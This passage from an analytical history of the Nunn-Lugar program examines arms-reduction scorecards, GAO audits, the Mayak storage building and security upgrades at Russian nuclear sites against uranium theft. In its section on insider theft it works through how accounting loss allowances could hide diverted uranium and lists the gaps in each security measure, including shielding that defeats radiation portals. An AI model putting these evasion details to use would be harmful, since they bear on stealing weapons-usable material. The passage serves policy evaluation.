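| Submarine missiles eliminated | A missile fired from such a tube | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | A whole vessel | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | A tunnel or shaft at a test site | 194 | 194 | 194 |
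| Chemical agent destroyed | A tonne | 39,986 | 4,127.8 | 5,476.6 |
| Warhead shipments by train | A trip to safer storage or to dismantling | none given | 616 | 829 |
| Warhead storage sites upgraded | A site with better security | none given | 24 | 24 |
| Biological laboratories secured | A laboratory | none given | 47 | 82 |

DTRA also published a "percent achieved" for each line, which gives the count as a share of the target, not of the original arsenal. The 7,616 warheads counted were 82 percent of the target but only 57 percent of the 13,300 in the baseline. The gap is widest for chemical weapons, where the count was 75 percent of the target but about 10 percent of Russia's declared stockpile.

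DTRA also changed its targets, so the percentage completed could fall even as the program destroyed more missiles. Its January 2013 edition lists 910 missiles destroyed out of a planned 1,041, or 87.4 percent. Four months later the count had risen to 926, but DTRA had raised the target to 1,288, so the percentage fell to 71.9.

The scorecard's lines also overlap. Scrapping one submarine adds one vessel, about 15 launch tubes (492 tubes divided by 33 submarines), and often the missiles and warheads that went with them, so adding the lines together would count the same submarine several times. The scorecard also doesn't subtract new weapons, so the total would rise even if Russia built a new missile for every old one it scrapped.

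The numbers also don't show who did the work. Russia removed the warheads and missiles from Kazakhstan, and the Defense Department then hired a contractor to destroy the empty silos. Ukrainian crews used American cranes, vehicles and fuel. In Russia, Russian workers did most of the cutting, using both American tools and their own. "Eliminated with Nunn-Lugar help" could therefore mean that the United States paid for nearly the whole job or that it supplied some of the equipment.

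### Why a deactivated warhead may still exist

Technicians deactivate a warhead by removing it from its missile, and Russia then decides what to do with it. *DTRA's Denuclearization Legacy*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes more than 7,600 warheads traveling to sites run by Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, for storage, disassembly or disposal. Only disassembly takes a warhead apart, and the scorecard has no line for it. A stored warhead could return to service if Russia still had a missile that fitted it.

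Supporters sometimes blurred the difference between deactivating warheads and destroying them. Lugar (2005) correctly used "deactivated" in the title *Nunn-Lugar deactivated more than 300 nuclear warheads in 2004*, but then described the scorecard as an account of weapons "dismantled and destroyed". Soskis also put the 7,514 warheads under "dismantling or elimination". The Congressional Research Service more carefully described the weapons as no longer actively deployed.

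Probably no one counted the warheads one by one. The total fell from 7,619 in June 2012 to 7,613 in January 2013 before rising to 7,616, and a cumulative count should not normally fall. DTRA wrote in a later fact sheet that destroying missiles deactivated "up to 7,616 associated warheads". The words "up to" and "associated" suggest that DTRA multiplied the number of missiles by the number of warheads each type could carry.

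Arms control treaties count warheads in much the same way. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998) attributes 932 warheads to Ukraine, although all the warheads there had already gone to Russia. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that limited both sides' long-range nuclear forces, warheads continued to count until the missiles or bombers assigned to carry them were destroyed. Almost half of Ukraine's 932 came from 46 missiles that the treaty counted at ten warheads each. DTRA may have used somewhat different rules, but its total is probably also a better measure of missiles and their capacity than of warheads.

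### What GAO found in 1994

GAO audited the program between October 1993 and July 1994, when the program planned to spend $969 million on 36 projects and had paid out about $50 million. *Reducing the Threat From the Former Soviet Union* (1994), the public version of a classified GAO report, assessed what American aid was likely to change for each of the program's objectives and reached widely different answers.

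The aid would change very little for warheads. Russian officials said they were dismantling 2,000 to 3,000 a year, and at the higher rate they could take apart as many as 24,000 of an estimated 30,000 by 2001. They did not want American help with this work, and the Defense Department agreed that Russia neither wanted nor needed it. The Russian position contradicted Mikhailov's appeal to the senators in October 1991. Both accounts came from officials whose figures outsiders could not check.

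The finding on missiles and bombers was more awkward for program officials, who had told Congress that Russia could not meet its START I obligations without aid. The treaty required the former Soviet states to reduce their delivery vehicles to 1,600 within seven years. They still had to eliminate about 530, but Russia's share was only about 200, provided that Ukraine and Kazakhstan eliminated theirs and Belarus sent its missiles back. Russian officials claimed to have eliminated more than 400 launchers in the previous four years, which was already enough to meet the treaty's three-year limits and get almost halfway to the seven-year ones. GAO calculated that Russia would finish in five years at that pace.

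The United States planned to spend $130 million on this work in Russia, including equipment such as cranes, bulldozers, welding gear and plasma cutters. Program officials acknowledged that Russia already had similar equipment. GAO wrote that they had overstated the need and "inaccurately justified" the aid. The officials then conceded that Russia could comply with START I without it, and said instead that Russia would need help with the deeper cuts of START II.

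GAO judged that the aid appeared crucial in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had fewer missiles to destroy than Russia but lacked the plants and equipment to destroy them, and the United States planned to cover more than 70 percent of the estimated cost. Kazakhstan needed technical help with its silos.

GAO's auditors also doubted that Russia would destroy its 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons without help. Russia lacked the technology to do it safely, and American officials expected it to give the work a low priority. The first $55 million of American aid would pay for plans and a laboratory, not for destroying weapons. The United States later helped build a plant at Shchuch'ye, where Russia had destroyed more than 2,365 tonnes of nerve agent by September 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). If GAO's judgment was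 right, the House was wrong to try to move money from chemical weapons to missiles in the 1999 budget, because Russia was already destroying missiles but could not manage the chemical weapons alone.

The forecast about START I soon proved correct. Russia met the treaty's limit on delivery vehicles by April 1995, about six years before the deadline. The first American equipment for this work had reached Russia only the previous September.

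### The reply that aid made the work faster

In its written reply to GAO, the Defense Department argued that the aid was useful even though Russia could finish without it. The Soviet breakup had left equipment, materials and skilled people stranded in the other new states. At long technical meetings, American experts had made the Russians justify each item they requested. The Russians had shown that the aid would let them destroy more weapons in the next two or three years than they had planned, mainly by clearing bottlenecks at the shipyards that cut up submarines.

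This is a reasonable argument, and GAO did not deny that the aid could make the work more efficient. It even dropped a suggestion that Congress delay some of the money. But the Defense Department had given the auditors only the Russian schedule with American aid. It could not produce the counterfactual, a schedule without aid, so nobody could work out how much time the aid would save.

The same gap appeared a year later in GAO's 1995 update. The Defense Department said the program had contributed to eliminating about 630 launchers and bombers since the Soviet collapse. Russia had destroyed more than 400 of them by July 1994, before any American equipment for the purpose arrived, so that equipment could have helped with at most about 230. The department also wrote that Russia was using American guillotine shears "today" to cut up bombers, but GAO found that the shears had not yet cut any.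 When GAO asked for evidence linking the aid to particular numbers of weapons, officials said the link might be impossible to determine.

START II's final limits were due at the start of 2003, or by the end of 2000 if the United States helped pay for Russia's cuts. The negotiators thus estimated that aid might save roughly two years. The treaty never took effect, so the estimate was never tested, but it shows how the benefit should be described. If Russia would have scrapped a missile in 2003 and American aid lets it do so in 2001, the aid has removed one missile for two years. That could be well worth paying for if those years are dangerous. The scorecard, however, counts one missile whether the aid removed it two years early or prevented Russia from keeping it indefinitely.

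Russia could sometimes remove even a serious obstacle to dismantling weapons without American help. In 1995 Russian officials told GAO that moving and disposing of rocket fuel was among their most serious problems and had once stopped work on missiles in Kazakhstan for three months. The United States spent nearly $100 million building a plant to dispose of the liquid fuel. During construction Russia used much of the fuel to launch space rockets, and in 2002 it told the Americans that it had none left for the plant. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers regard this as an exception in a program that had spent more than $4 billion. The case is useful because it shows, as few others do, what Russia did about a problem before the American solution was ready.

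GAO's findings from 1994 and 1995 do not settle whether Russia would have destroyed the weapons anyway in later years. Russia's finances got worse in the late 1990s, and its missile cuts went well beyond START I. In 2003 GAO called support for Russia's elimination of delivery vehicles the most important progress the United States had made, but that judgment does not show how much of the work Russia would have skipped without American support. When the agreement behind the program expired in 2013, Russia took over the cost of destroying its missiles, bombers and chemical weapons. It was much richer by then than in the 1990s, so its willingness to pay in 2013 is weak evidence about what it would have done in 1996.

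### Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

The program's supporters usually present the disarmament of these three countries as its greatest success. GAO found that aid was crucial to destroying missiles and silos in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Whether aid persuaded the governments to give up their warheads is a separate and more important question, because a country with silos but no warheads is not a nuclear power.

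GAO's figures for spring 1995 show that little dismantling aid had arrived by the time the warheads were leaving. The last column, from the Congressional Research Service, covers the years up to 2011.

| Country | Dismantling aid paid out by May 1995 | Progress by spring 1995 | Dismantling money in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | $19.3 million | About 700 warheads, or 40 percent, returned to Russia | $590.8 million |
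| Kazakhstan | Less than $50,000 | All warheads removed by Russia | $64.6 million |
| Belarus | None | More than 45 missiles withdrawn by Russia | $3.3 million |

Payments lagged behind the work, and contractors in Ukraine had already done more than $52 million worth by March 1995. But in Kazakhstan the warheads had gone before the silo work began, and in Belarus the withdrawal was well advanced without any dismantling aid. American equipment therefore cannot have made those two withdrawals possible. Destroying the silos afterwards made it harder for Kazakhstan to reverse its decision, but this was a smaller achievement than removing the warheads.

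An even earlier withdrawal also suggests that Russia would have removed some weapons without the program's help. It had finished removing short-range nuclear warheads from the other former Soviet states before the program delivered its first armored blankets, in July 1992, to protect warheads in transit.

The Defense and State Departments argued in 1995 that GAO had overlooked the program's political leverage, and that the promise of American money had been a significant factor in the three governments' decisions. GAO did not dispute that the program had a political side, but it had set out to measure only the material effects. The departments were judging their own policy, and their examples did not separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the equipment.

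The promise was also only one of several pressures and inducements. Moscow wanted the warheads back and had kept control of the launch codes, so none of the three governments could simply fire the missiles on its territory. To keep a working arsenal, they would have needed their own command system and a way to maintain the Russian-built warheads, while struggling to pay for much else. All three had accepted non-nuclear status in the Lisbon Protocol of 1992, before the program had delivered much.

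Ukraine bargained longest, and in January 1994 its president agreed with the American and Russian presidents to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, security assurances and help with the dismantling. The United States, Russia and Britain signed the assurances in Budapest that December. Because these inducements came as a package, we cannot tell from the outcome how much Ukraine would have insisted on if one had been missing.

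One hint that the money was not decisive by itself is that Ukraine took nearly a year to sign the agreement that would release its first $135 million in dismantling aid. A government that mainly wanted the money would have had good reason to hurry. But GAO blamed such delays partly on political disarray in the new states, so Ukraine may have badly wanted the money and still been slow to collect it.

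The evidence that aid helped Ukraine carry out its decision is stronger. After an emergency request, Ukraine received cranes, all-terrain vehicles, truck batteries, power saws, gasoline and diesel, which it used to help return warheads to Russia. Ukrainian officials told GAO that they could not go on dismantling without continued aid. They had an incentive to say this because the United States was funding the work, but GAO had independently concluded that Ukraine lacked the necessary equipment, especially for silos. It seems fair to credit the program with much of the silo destruction in Ukraine and Kazakhstan and with speeding up the return of Ukraine's warheads. Its influence on Ukraine's decision to give up the weapons could have been large or small, and any influence on the decisions of Belarus and Kazakhstan would have come almost entirely from the promise of aid.

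### The storage building at Mayak

The program's largest project for handling material from warheads was a fortified storage building at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals, meant to hold plutonium and highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons. Russian atomic energy officials said in the early 1990s that they were running out of room for this material and that the shortage would eventually slow the dismantling. American agencies could not confirm the shortage. Some of them thought the Russian Defense Ministry had enough space, which the atomic energy ministry had argued against using.

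In 1994 American officials estimated that the building would cost $315 million, of which the United States had agreed to pay $90 million for design and equipment. A Russian study soon raised the estimate to about $677 million. Russia also redesigned the building without consulting the Americans, which made roughly 30 percent of the American design work irrelevant, and the United States froze deliveries of construction equipment for several months. After Russia failed to pay its share, the estimated American cost passed $640 million.

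The United States and Russia eventually dropped the second of the project's two planned wings. GAO (2003) reported that the United States planned to spend $385 million on the smaller version. Builders finished the first wing, which had room for material from about 25,000 warheads, in December 2003. Russia began loading it in July 2006.

Russia did not use the building for any warheads it dismantled before July 2006, so the supposed shortage of space had not stopped the work. The building might have allowed Russia to dismantle more warheads after that, but the United States could not check.

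American negotiators wanted to confirm that the material stored at Mayak came from dismantled weapons, that it was secure and that Russia would not put it into new weapons. Russian officials would agree only as part of a wider arrangement that gave them similar access in the United States. Russia was also not obliged to store all of its surplus material at Mayak. Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. According to *Mayak Production Association*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that Nunn co-founded, the governments resolved several disagreements over transparency and access before loading began. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2012 that they were still negotiating, with little progress, over a way to confirm where the material had come from. Both accounts could be true if the governments settled enough to open the building but did not agree on how to check the material's origin.

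The building also holds less than the 50 tonnes of plutonium originally planned. According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, the head of Russia's atomic energy agency was able to cut that amount because the two governments had never signed an agreement on the form the facility would take. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) puts the plutonium there at 25 tonnes. That is still enough for thousands of bombs, and keeping it in a modern vault is probably safer than leaving it in older buildings.

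Safe storage does not guarantee that the plutonium will stay out of weapons. Russia had promised not to use it for that purpose, and in 2000 it signed an agreement with the United States under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016. In October 2025 the lower house of its parliament voted to leave it (Nuclear News, *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement*, 2025).

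### When an effect is easier to demonstrate

The three conditions that Johnson gave the Senate in 2000 (shared goals, a tangible threat and good working relations) help explain why GAO could show results for some projects and not others. Destroying launchers met all three. START and its protocols set goals that each side could verify, Americans could see the wreckage, and relations with the main ministries were generally good. Johnson added that Ukraine and Kazakhstan had little capacity to do the work themselves.

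| Condition | Launchers in Ukraine and Kazakhstan | Launchers in Russia | Mayak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal that both sides could verify | Yes | Yes | No |
| Results that Americans could see | Yes | Yes | The building, but not the origin of its contents |
| Good working relations | Generally | Generally | Often strained |
| Recipient unable to do the work alone | Largely | No, at least for START I | Disputed |

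The first three conditions help an auditor confirm that the work took place, and only the last concerns whether it would have happened without the program. Russia's launchers illustrate the difference best. An American inspector could check a demolished silo against the treaty and still not know whether Russia would have demolished it that year anyway. Johnson was accordingly more cautious about Russia. He said that the program had played a crucial role in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and that "less demonstrably" it appeared to have helped Russia reduce its forces.

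Mayak failed most of the tests. Without access, Johnson said, the project's demonstrable impact would depend on how much the building helped Russia store the material more securely. The Energy Department had a similar difficulty with its security upgrades, because most of the material was in places its staff could not enter.

Most of the dismantling money went to Russia, where it is hardest to show that the weapons would have survived without the program. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, Congress provided about $1.75 billion for eliminating long-range weapons there, or 73 percent of the roughly $2.4 billion for all four countries. The Russian figure includes a small sum for Ukraine in the last year. This division made military sense because Russia had by far the largest arsenal and its missiles still threatened the United States. But it also means that any estimate of the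 program's overall effect depends heavily on Russia, where the effect is least certain.

### Discounting one line of the scorecard

A rough calculation shows how much the answer can vary. DTRA did not divide the scorecard's totals by country, so the warhead total cannot be split reliably, but the total of 498 silos is easier to split. GAO reported 176 silos in Ukraine and more than 100 in Kazakhstan, and Belarus had only mobile missiles. If the final count includes all the silos in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan's figure is rounded down to 100, about 222 were in Russia.

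The number of additional silos in each country is the number eliminated multiplied by one minus the share that would have been eliminated anyway. With 176 silos and a share of 25 percent, for example, the program gets credit for 132. The shares in the table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Country | Silos | Generous to the program | Middle case | Harsh |
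|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 | 10% anyway: 158 additional | 25% anyway: 132 additional | 50% anyway: 88 additional |
| Kazakhstan | 100 | 10% anyway: 90 additional | 25% anyway: 75 additional | 50% anyway: 50 additional |
| Russia | 222 | 50% anyway: 111 additional | 90% anyway: 22 additional | 100% anyway: none additional |
| **Total** | **498** | **359, or 72%** | **229, or 46%** | **138, or 28%** |

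The middle case follows GAO's early findings and assumes that most of the work in Ukraine and Kazakhstan depended on aid, while little of the work in Russia did. Even in the harsh case, the program accounts for 138 silos, so doubts about Russia do not eliminate its effect. But the range from 138 to 359 is wide, and about half of it comes from the assumption about Russia. In the middle case, Ukraine and Kazakhstan account for 90 percent of the additional silos, although they received only about 27 percent of the dismantling money. These shares are not a fair comparison of value for money, because the money spent in Russia also paid for scrapping submarines and mobile missiles, which the silo count leaves out.

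The table also treats each silo as either destroyed or kept for good, so it is not a fair test of the Defense Department's argument about speed. Suppose Russia would have destroyed all 222 of its silos anyway, but two years later. The program would then have eliminated no additional silos in Russia, but it would have taken 222 silos out of use two years early, a total of 444 silo-years. Whether that was worth the money depends on how dangerous the silos would have been during those two years, which a count of silos doesn't measure.

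## Did better security at nuclear sites prevent thefts?

The Energy Department's security upgrades are harder to judge than the destruction of missiles, because a demolished silo would take years to rebuild, while a locked storeroom protects uranium only as long as staff maintain and use the lock. Evaluators can study how earlier thieves got weapons-usable material out and count the buildings that have new doors and sensors. The record of thefts is a short list of cases from the early 1990s, followed by a long quiet period.

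### How an insider steals uranium

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. He took it home a few dozen grams at a time over several months. The institute accepted that about 3 percent of the uranium it processed would be lost as waste. Smirnov wasted less than that and kept the difference, so the books still balanced. Police arrested him by chance that October, when they stopped some of his neighbors on suspicion of stealing batteries. Until then the institute had not noticed any uranium missing.

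Suppose a workshop processes 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a month and writes off 3 percent, or 1.5 kilograms. A careful worker who loses only 2 percent could use this method to take half a kilogram a month without the records showing it. After 50 months he would have 25 kilograms. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) gives that as roughly the minimum amount of highly enriched uranium terrorists would need for a bomb, and 8 kilograms as the figure for plutonium.

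Soviet security was poorly suited to stopping such a man. It relied on close surveillance of workers and severe punishment for breaking the rules, and both weakened when the state did. The American upgrades relied on equipment and procedures instead.

| Measure | How it stops or reveals a theft | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, bricked-up windows and strong doors | They delay an intruder until guards arrive | Employees with a right to enter |
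| Two-person rule | Nobody handles material alone, so a thief needs an accomplice | Two people working together |
| Seals on containers | A broken seal shows that someone opened the container | Loose material in a workshop |
| Portal monitors | A radiation detector at the exit sounds an alarm | Shielded uranium, or another way out |
| Measured inventories | Staff weigh and test the material and compare the result with the books | Losses smaller than the measurement error |
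| Consolidation | Guards have fewer buildings to watch | Theft while the material is moving |
| Removal | The site has nothing left to steal | Theft at the new site |

A portal monitor would probably have caught Smirnov if he had carried the uranium in his pocket. But highly enriched uranium gives off radiation so weak that a little lead can hide it, so well-run sites also use metal detectors to find the lead. Plutonium is easier to detect because it also emits neutrons, which pass through lead.

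Inventories reveal a theft only after it has happened, but they still help. Police can start looking before the thief finds a buyer, and a worker who expects a careful count may decide not to steal. But no plant can measure everything exactly. If a plant holds a tonne of material and measures the total to within 1 percent, 10 kilograms can go missing without clearly showing up.

The Energy Department upgraded security in two stages. "Rapid" upgrades took 6 to 12 months and included bricked-up windows, better locks, container seals and the two-person rule. "Comprehensive" upgrades usually followed over the next 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, central alarm stations and computerized inventories. The rapid stage was aimed mainly at outsiders, although Smirnov had been an insider. Protection against insiders depended on the comprehensive stage.

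### What counted as secured

In March 2000 Johnson told the Senate that the Energy Department had spent $481 million to protect about 7 percent (about 45 tonnes) of the 650 tonnes of weapons-usable material in the former Soviet Union. The main obstacle was the department's lack of access to Russia's nuclear weapons complex, which held 90 percent of the material. The department could not always find out which buildings held the material, let alone design an alarm system for them.

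The share seemed to rise very quickly after that.

| Date of the figure | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Material protected | 7% of 650 tonnes |
| February 2001 | Material with improved security | 32% of 600 tonnes |
| February 2001 | Civilian and naval fuel buildings with finished systems | 73 of 125, or 58% |
| September 2006 | Buildings "secured" | 175 of 210, or 83% |
| September 2006 | Buildings "secured" with all planned upgrades finished | 124 of 210, or 59% |
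| September 2006 | Material in "secured" buildings | About 300 of 600 tonnes, or 50% |

The lower estimate of the total, 600 tonnes, explains almost none of the increase from 7 to 32 percent, because 45 tonnes is about 8 percent of 600. Part of the increase may come from a looser criterion. Johnson's figure covered material under upgraded systems. The later figure, which GAO repeated to the House in March 2003, covered material for which American systems had "helped improve" security, which can include material under half-finished systems. Most of the progress by 2001 was at civilian sites and naval fuel stores, and Russia was still refusing access to 73 percent of the buildings in the weapons complex that held weapons-usable material.

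Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier at Harvard, who wrote the early editions of the yearly report *Securing the Bomb*, preferred to count only material with comprehensive upgrades. By that measure, the program had covered about a quarter of the material in the former Soviet Union by the end of fiscal 2004, after more than a decade of work. The 2004 edition reported that less material had received upgrades in the two years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, than in the two years before, although the attacks had made nuclear terrorism a much bigger public concern.

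In February 2006 the Energy Department switched from tracking the percentage of material secured to counting secured buildings. Buildings were easier to define than a share of an uncertain total, but the new measure counted a laboratory with a few kilograms the same as a warehouse with many tonnes. The department also counted a building as secure once it had rapid upgrades, even if comprehensive ones were still planned. GAO found that upgrades were unfinished at 51 of the 175 buildings counted as secure. Department officials acknowledged that rapid upgrades alone did not meet all their goals for reducing risk at most buildings.

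The target of 210 buildings left out two sites that were involved in making Russian warheads and held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material. Rosatom had turned down every American proposal for them, including some that required less access. The department could therefore have met its target in full without improving security for a large part of the material. GAO recommended that the department revise its measures, and it agreed.

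American officials also had trouble checking work they had paid for. Where Russia would not let a full team in, they accepted photographs and videotapes taken before and after equipment was installed, a visit by one team member, or a written certificate from the site's director. A photograph can show that a camera was installed, but not whether a guard is monitoring it. Rosatom also refused GAO's auditors entry to its facilities when they visited Russia for the 2007 audit, so they instead saw four civilian, educational and research sites that Rosatom did not control.

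### Keeping the equipment working

When the Energy Department began installing security systems in 1995, it assumed Russia would pay to run them. Russian officials soon said they could not afford to, and by February 2001 the department planned to spend $171 million on warranties, operating procedures and training. GAO's audit *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, published that month, recommended a long-term system for checking that the installed equipment could still detect and delay a thief. Six years later, the department still had no information system for tracking whether Russia would be able to maintain the security systems by 2013, the deadline Congress had set.

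By 2007 the Defense and Energy Departments had spent about $920 million improving security for Russia's warheads in transport and at 62 storage and transfer sites. But they had not agreed with Russia on how Americans could visit 44 of those sites to check whether the upgrades were being maintained.

Staff habits could weaken security even at a site with good equipment. Bunn's reports described guards who patrolled without ammunition and employees who propped open security doors for convenience. We can't tell from these cases how common such habits were, but they are a good reason not to judge security by the number of doors installed. A reliable measure would have to include tests in which someone tries to break in.

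### The known thefts

Most of the cases that worried American officials came to light between 1992 and 1994. The table lists the main ones and the better-documented seizures since then.

| Date | Place | Material | Suspected origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Podolsk, Russia | 1.5 kg of uranium, 90% enriched | Luch institute |
| July 1993 | Andreeva Bay, near Murmansk, Russia | 1.8 kg of uranium, 36% | Naval fuel store |
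| November 1993 | Sevmorput shipyard, Murmansk, Russia | About 4.5 kg of uranium, about 20% | Naval fuel store |
| March 1994 | St. Petersburg, Russia | 3 kg of uranium, 90% | Fuel plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow |
| August 1994 | Munich, Germany | 363 g of plutonium | Russia, possibly a research institute in Obninsk |
| December 1994 | Prague, Czech Republic | 2.7 kg of uranium, 88% | Russia, possibly Obninsk |
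| May 1999 | Ruse, Bulgaria | 10 g of uranium, 73% | Russia, possibly Mayak |
| July 2001 | Paris, France | 0.5 g of uranium, 73% | As in Ruse |
| June 2003 | Georgian border | 170 g of uranium, 89% | Unknown, possibly Russia |
| February 2006 | Tbilisi, Georgia | 80 to 100 g of uranium, 89% | Unknown, possibly Russia |
| March 2010 | Tbilisi, Georgia | 18 g of uranium, 89% | Unknown |
| June 2011 | Chisinau, Moldova | 4 g of uranium, 73% | As in Ruse |

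The five thefts and seizures involving kilograms of uranium total about 13.5 kilograms, some of it enriched far less than a bomb maker would want. That is less than the 25 kilograms in GAO's rule of thumb. The cases are worrying mainly because the thieves had so little trouble. The military investigator of the Sevmorput theft remarked that potatoes were probably better guarded. A naval officer there went through a gap in the fence, forced a padlock, broke pieces off some fuel assemblies and left with them in a bag. A guard noticed the open door about half a day later.

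These details are some of the best evidence for the upgrades. An alarmed door and a sound fence would have made the Sevmorput theft much harder, and careful measurement would have made Smirnov's bookkeeping trick risky. Both men exploited weaknesses that the program later fixed at many sites. But these cases don't show that the upgrades stopped later thieves, since there may have been few.

The Munich case is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Undercover German agents had posed as rich buyers, and German journalists later accused the intelligence service of creating the deal. A sting can prompt someone to obtain plutonium as well as expose a thief who already has it. Russia also denied that the material was Russian.

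### Old thefts behind new seizures

The small seizures after 1995 could mean that thieves were still getting past the new security, or that somebody was selling from a stock stolen years earlier. Chemists can narrow this down a little by measuring the thorium in a sample, which shows when the uranium was last purified. Purification removes the thorium that has built up through radioactive decay, and new thorium then accumulates at a known rate.

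The Bulgarian sample dated to 1993. Its unusual enrichment matched the samples from Paris and Moldova, and in 2015 American officials told the Center for Public Integrity, a news organization, that all three probably came from one stock, perhaps from the Mayak complex. Russian analysts dated the uranium from the 2006 Georgian case to more than ten years before the seizure. Both dates are consistent with the uranium having been stolen long before it was seized.

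But the purification date is only the earliest date someone could have stolen the uranium. A container filled in 1993 could have stayed on a shelf until 1998, when a thief carried it out through an upgraded gate or from a building the Americans never entered. To know whether the upgrades came before the theft, investigators would need to know which building the uranium came from and when its security was upgraded, and Russia has not disclosed either. The three matching samples seem most likely to have come from a single stock stolen in the 1990s, which would explain why the same rare material turned up in small amounts over 12 years.

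That explanation is only partly reassuring. The seller in the 2006 case claimed to have another two or three kilograms, which nobody has found. He may have been lying, as sellers of stolen uranium often do. If he was telling the truth, better site security came too late for that material, and only police work or border checks can recover it.

### The IAEA's count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps the main international record of such cases. It logged 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 359 of them were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 3,147 probably were not, and the intent behind the other 1,120 was unclear.

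Very few of these incidents are related to bombs. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 14 percent involved nuclear material of any kind, including ordinary uranium. Much of the rest involved radioactive sources from hospitals and factories, or contaminated scrap metal. Over half of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database took place during authorized transport, when a site's fences and portal monitors can't prevent them. Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon involved grams. According to the IAEA's current account, the last of the few seizures involving kilograms was in 1994, although its older lists also included 1.7 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 21 percent, found in Moscow in June 1995.

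Annual totals can mislead because they depend on how and when states report incidents. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of earlier events, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). A jump in 2006 and 2007 came from one country changing its reporting practice. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025.

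The count of serious cases is more useful. IAEA (2025) classed three incidents from 2024 as likely trafficking or malicious use, and JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, noted in a summary of the data that none involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded, because nobody reports a successful sale.

### What the silence can show

Suppose thefts that eventually come to light occur independently, at an average rate of *r* a year. If we divide a period of *T* years into *n* very short intervals, the chance of such a theft in each is about *rT/n*, so the chance that none occurs in any of them is about (1 − *rT/n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rT*), the probability of no such thefts in *T* years if the rate stays the same.

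The five kilogram-scale cases between 1992 and 1994 give a rate of about 1.7 a year. The table also uses two lower rates, because a rate taken from the worst three years on record is probably too high.

| Known thefts a year | 5 years (1995–1999) | 11 years (2015–2025) | 31 years (1995–2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (five in three years) | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 90 million | Practically zero |
| 0.5 (one in two years) | 8% | 0.4% | 1 in 5 million |
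| 0.1 (one in ten years) | 61% | 33% | 4.5% |

If the early rate had continued, the world should have learned of about 52 more kilogram-scale cases by the end of 2025. We can safely conclude that something changed, but we can't tell what from the formula, because it contains only the rate of *known* thefts. That rate is the number of actual thefts multiplied by the share that become known, and both can fall for many reasons.

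| Explanation for 1995–2025 | Thefts, compared with 1992–94 | Share coming to light, compared with 1992–94 | Known cases expected | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 100% | 100% | 52 | Practically zero |
| Security upgrades stopped nearly every thief | 1% | 100% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Steady wages and better policing stopped nearly every thief | 1% | 100% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Thieves carried on and hardly anyone found out | 100% | 1% | 0.5 | 60% |
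| Several of these together | 4% | 25% | 0.5 | 60% |

The last four explanations all predict an absence of reported thefts, so that absence is no reason to prefer one of them over the others. They differ in how well they fit other evidence.

The timing suggests that the upgrades were not the main reason known cases stopped, at least at first. The period without known cases began in 1995, the same year the Energy Department set up its program, and five years later the upgrades covered 7 percent of the material. If the risk had been spread evenly over all the material and the upgrades had stopped every theft from the part they covered, the expected number of known cases for 1995 to 1999 would have fallen only from 8.3 to 7.7. The chance of seeing none would still have been about 1 in 2,300.

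The risk was not spread evenly, though. The known thieves stole from research institutes, fuel plants and naval stores, much the same kinds of site that received upgrades first. None of the pre-1995 cases in the table has a confirmed source inside the closed weapons complex, which held 90 percent of the material. The first 7 percent of the material to be secured may therefore have carried far more than 7 percent of the risk. The chance of five years with no known thefts would have been 1.5 percent if the upgrades had halved the risk from the start of 1995, and 43 percent if they had cut it by 90 percent. A reduction anywhere near 90 percent is implausible for 1995 or 1996, because most of the equipment was not yet in place.

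The Russian economy does not explain the low number of thefts in those years any better. It shrank for most of the decade, many nuclear workers went months without pay, and the government defaulted on its debts in 1998. If poverty alone had driven the thefts, there should have been many in the late 1990s. Economic recovery becomes a serious rival explanation only after about 2000, when the upgrades also began to cover a large share of the material. Security and the economy then improved together, so no one can separate their effects from the dates alone.

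Changes in the market may explain part of the early lull in known cases. Smirnov and the Murmansk thieves had stolen first and looked for a buyer afterwards. By 1995 would-be thieves had read about several arrests, no thief was known to have got rich, and the scandal over Munich had made German agents less eager to pose as buyers. With fewer false buyers, both actual thefts and seizures would have dropped. The early cases may also have come in a burst, when the Soviet system of control had just failed and the easiest material to steal was still available. A burst would violate the formula's assumptions that thefts are independent and occur at a steady rate.

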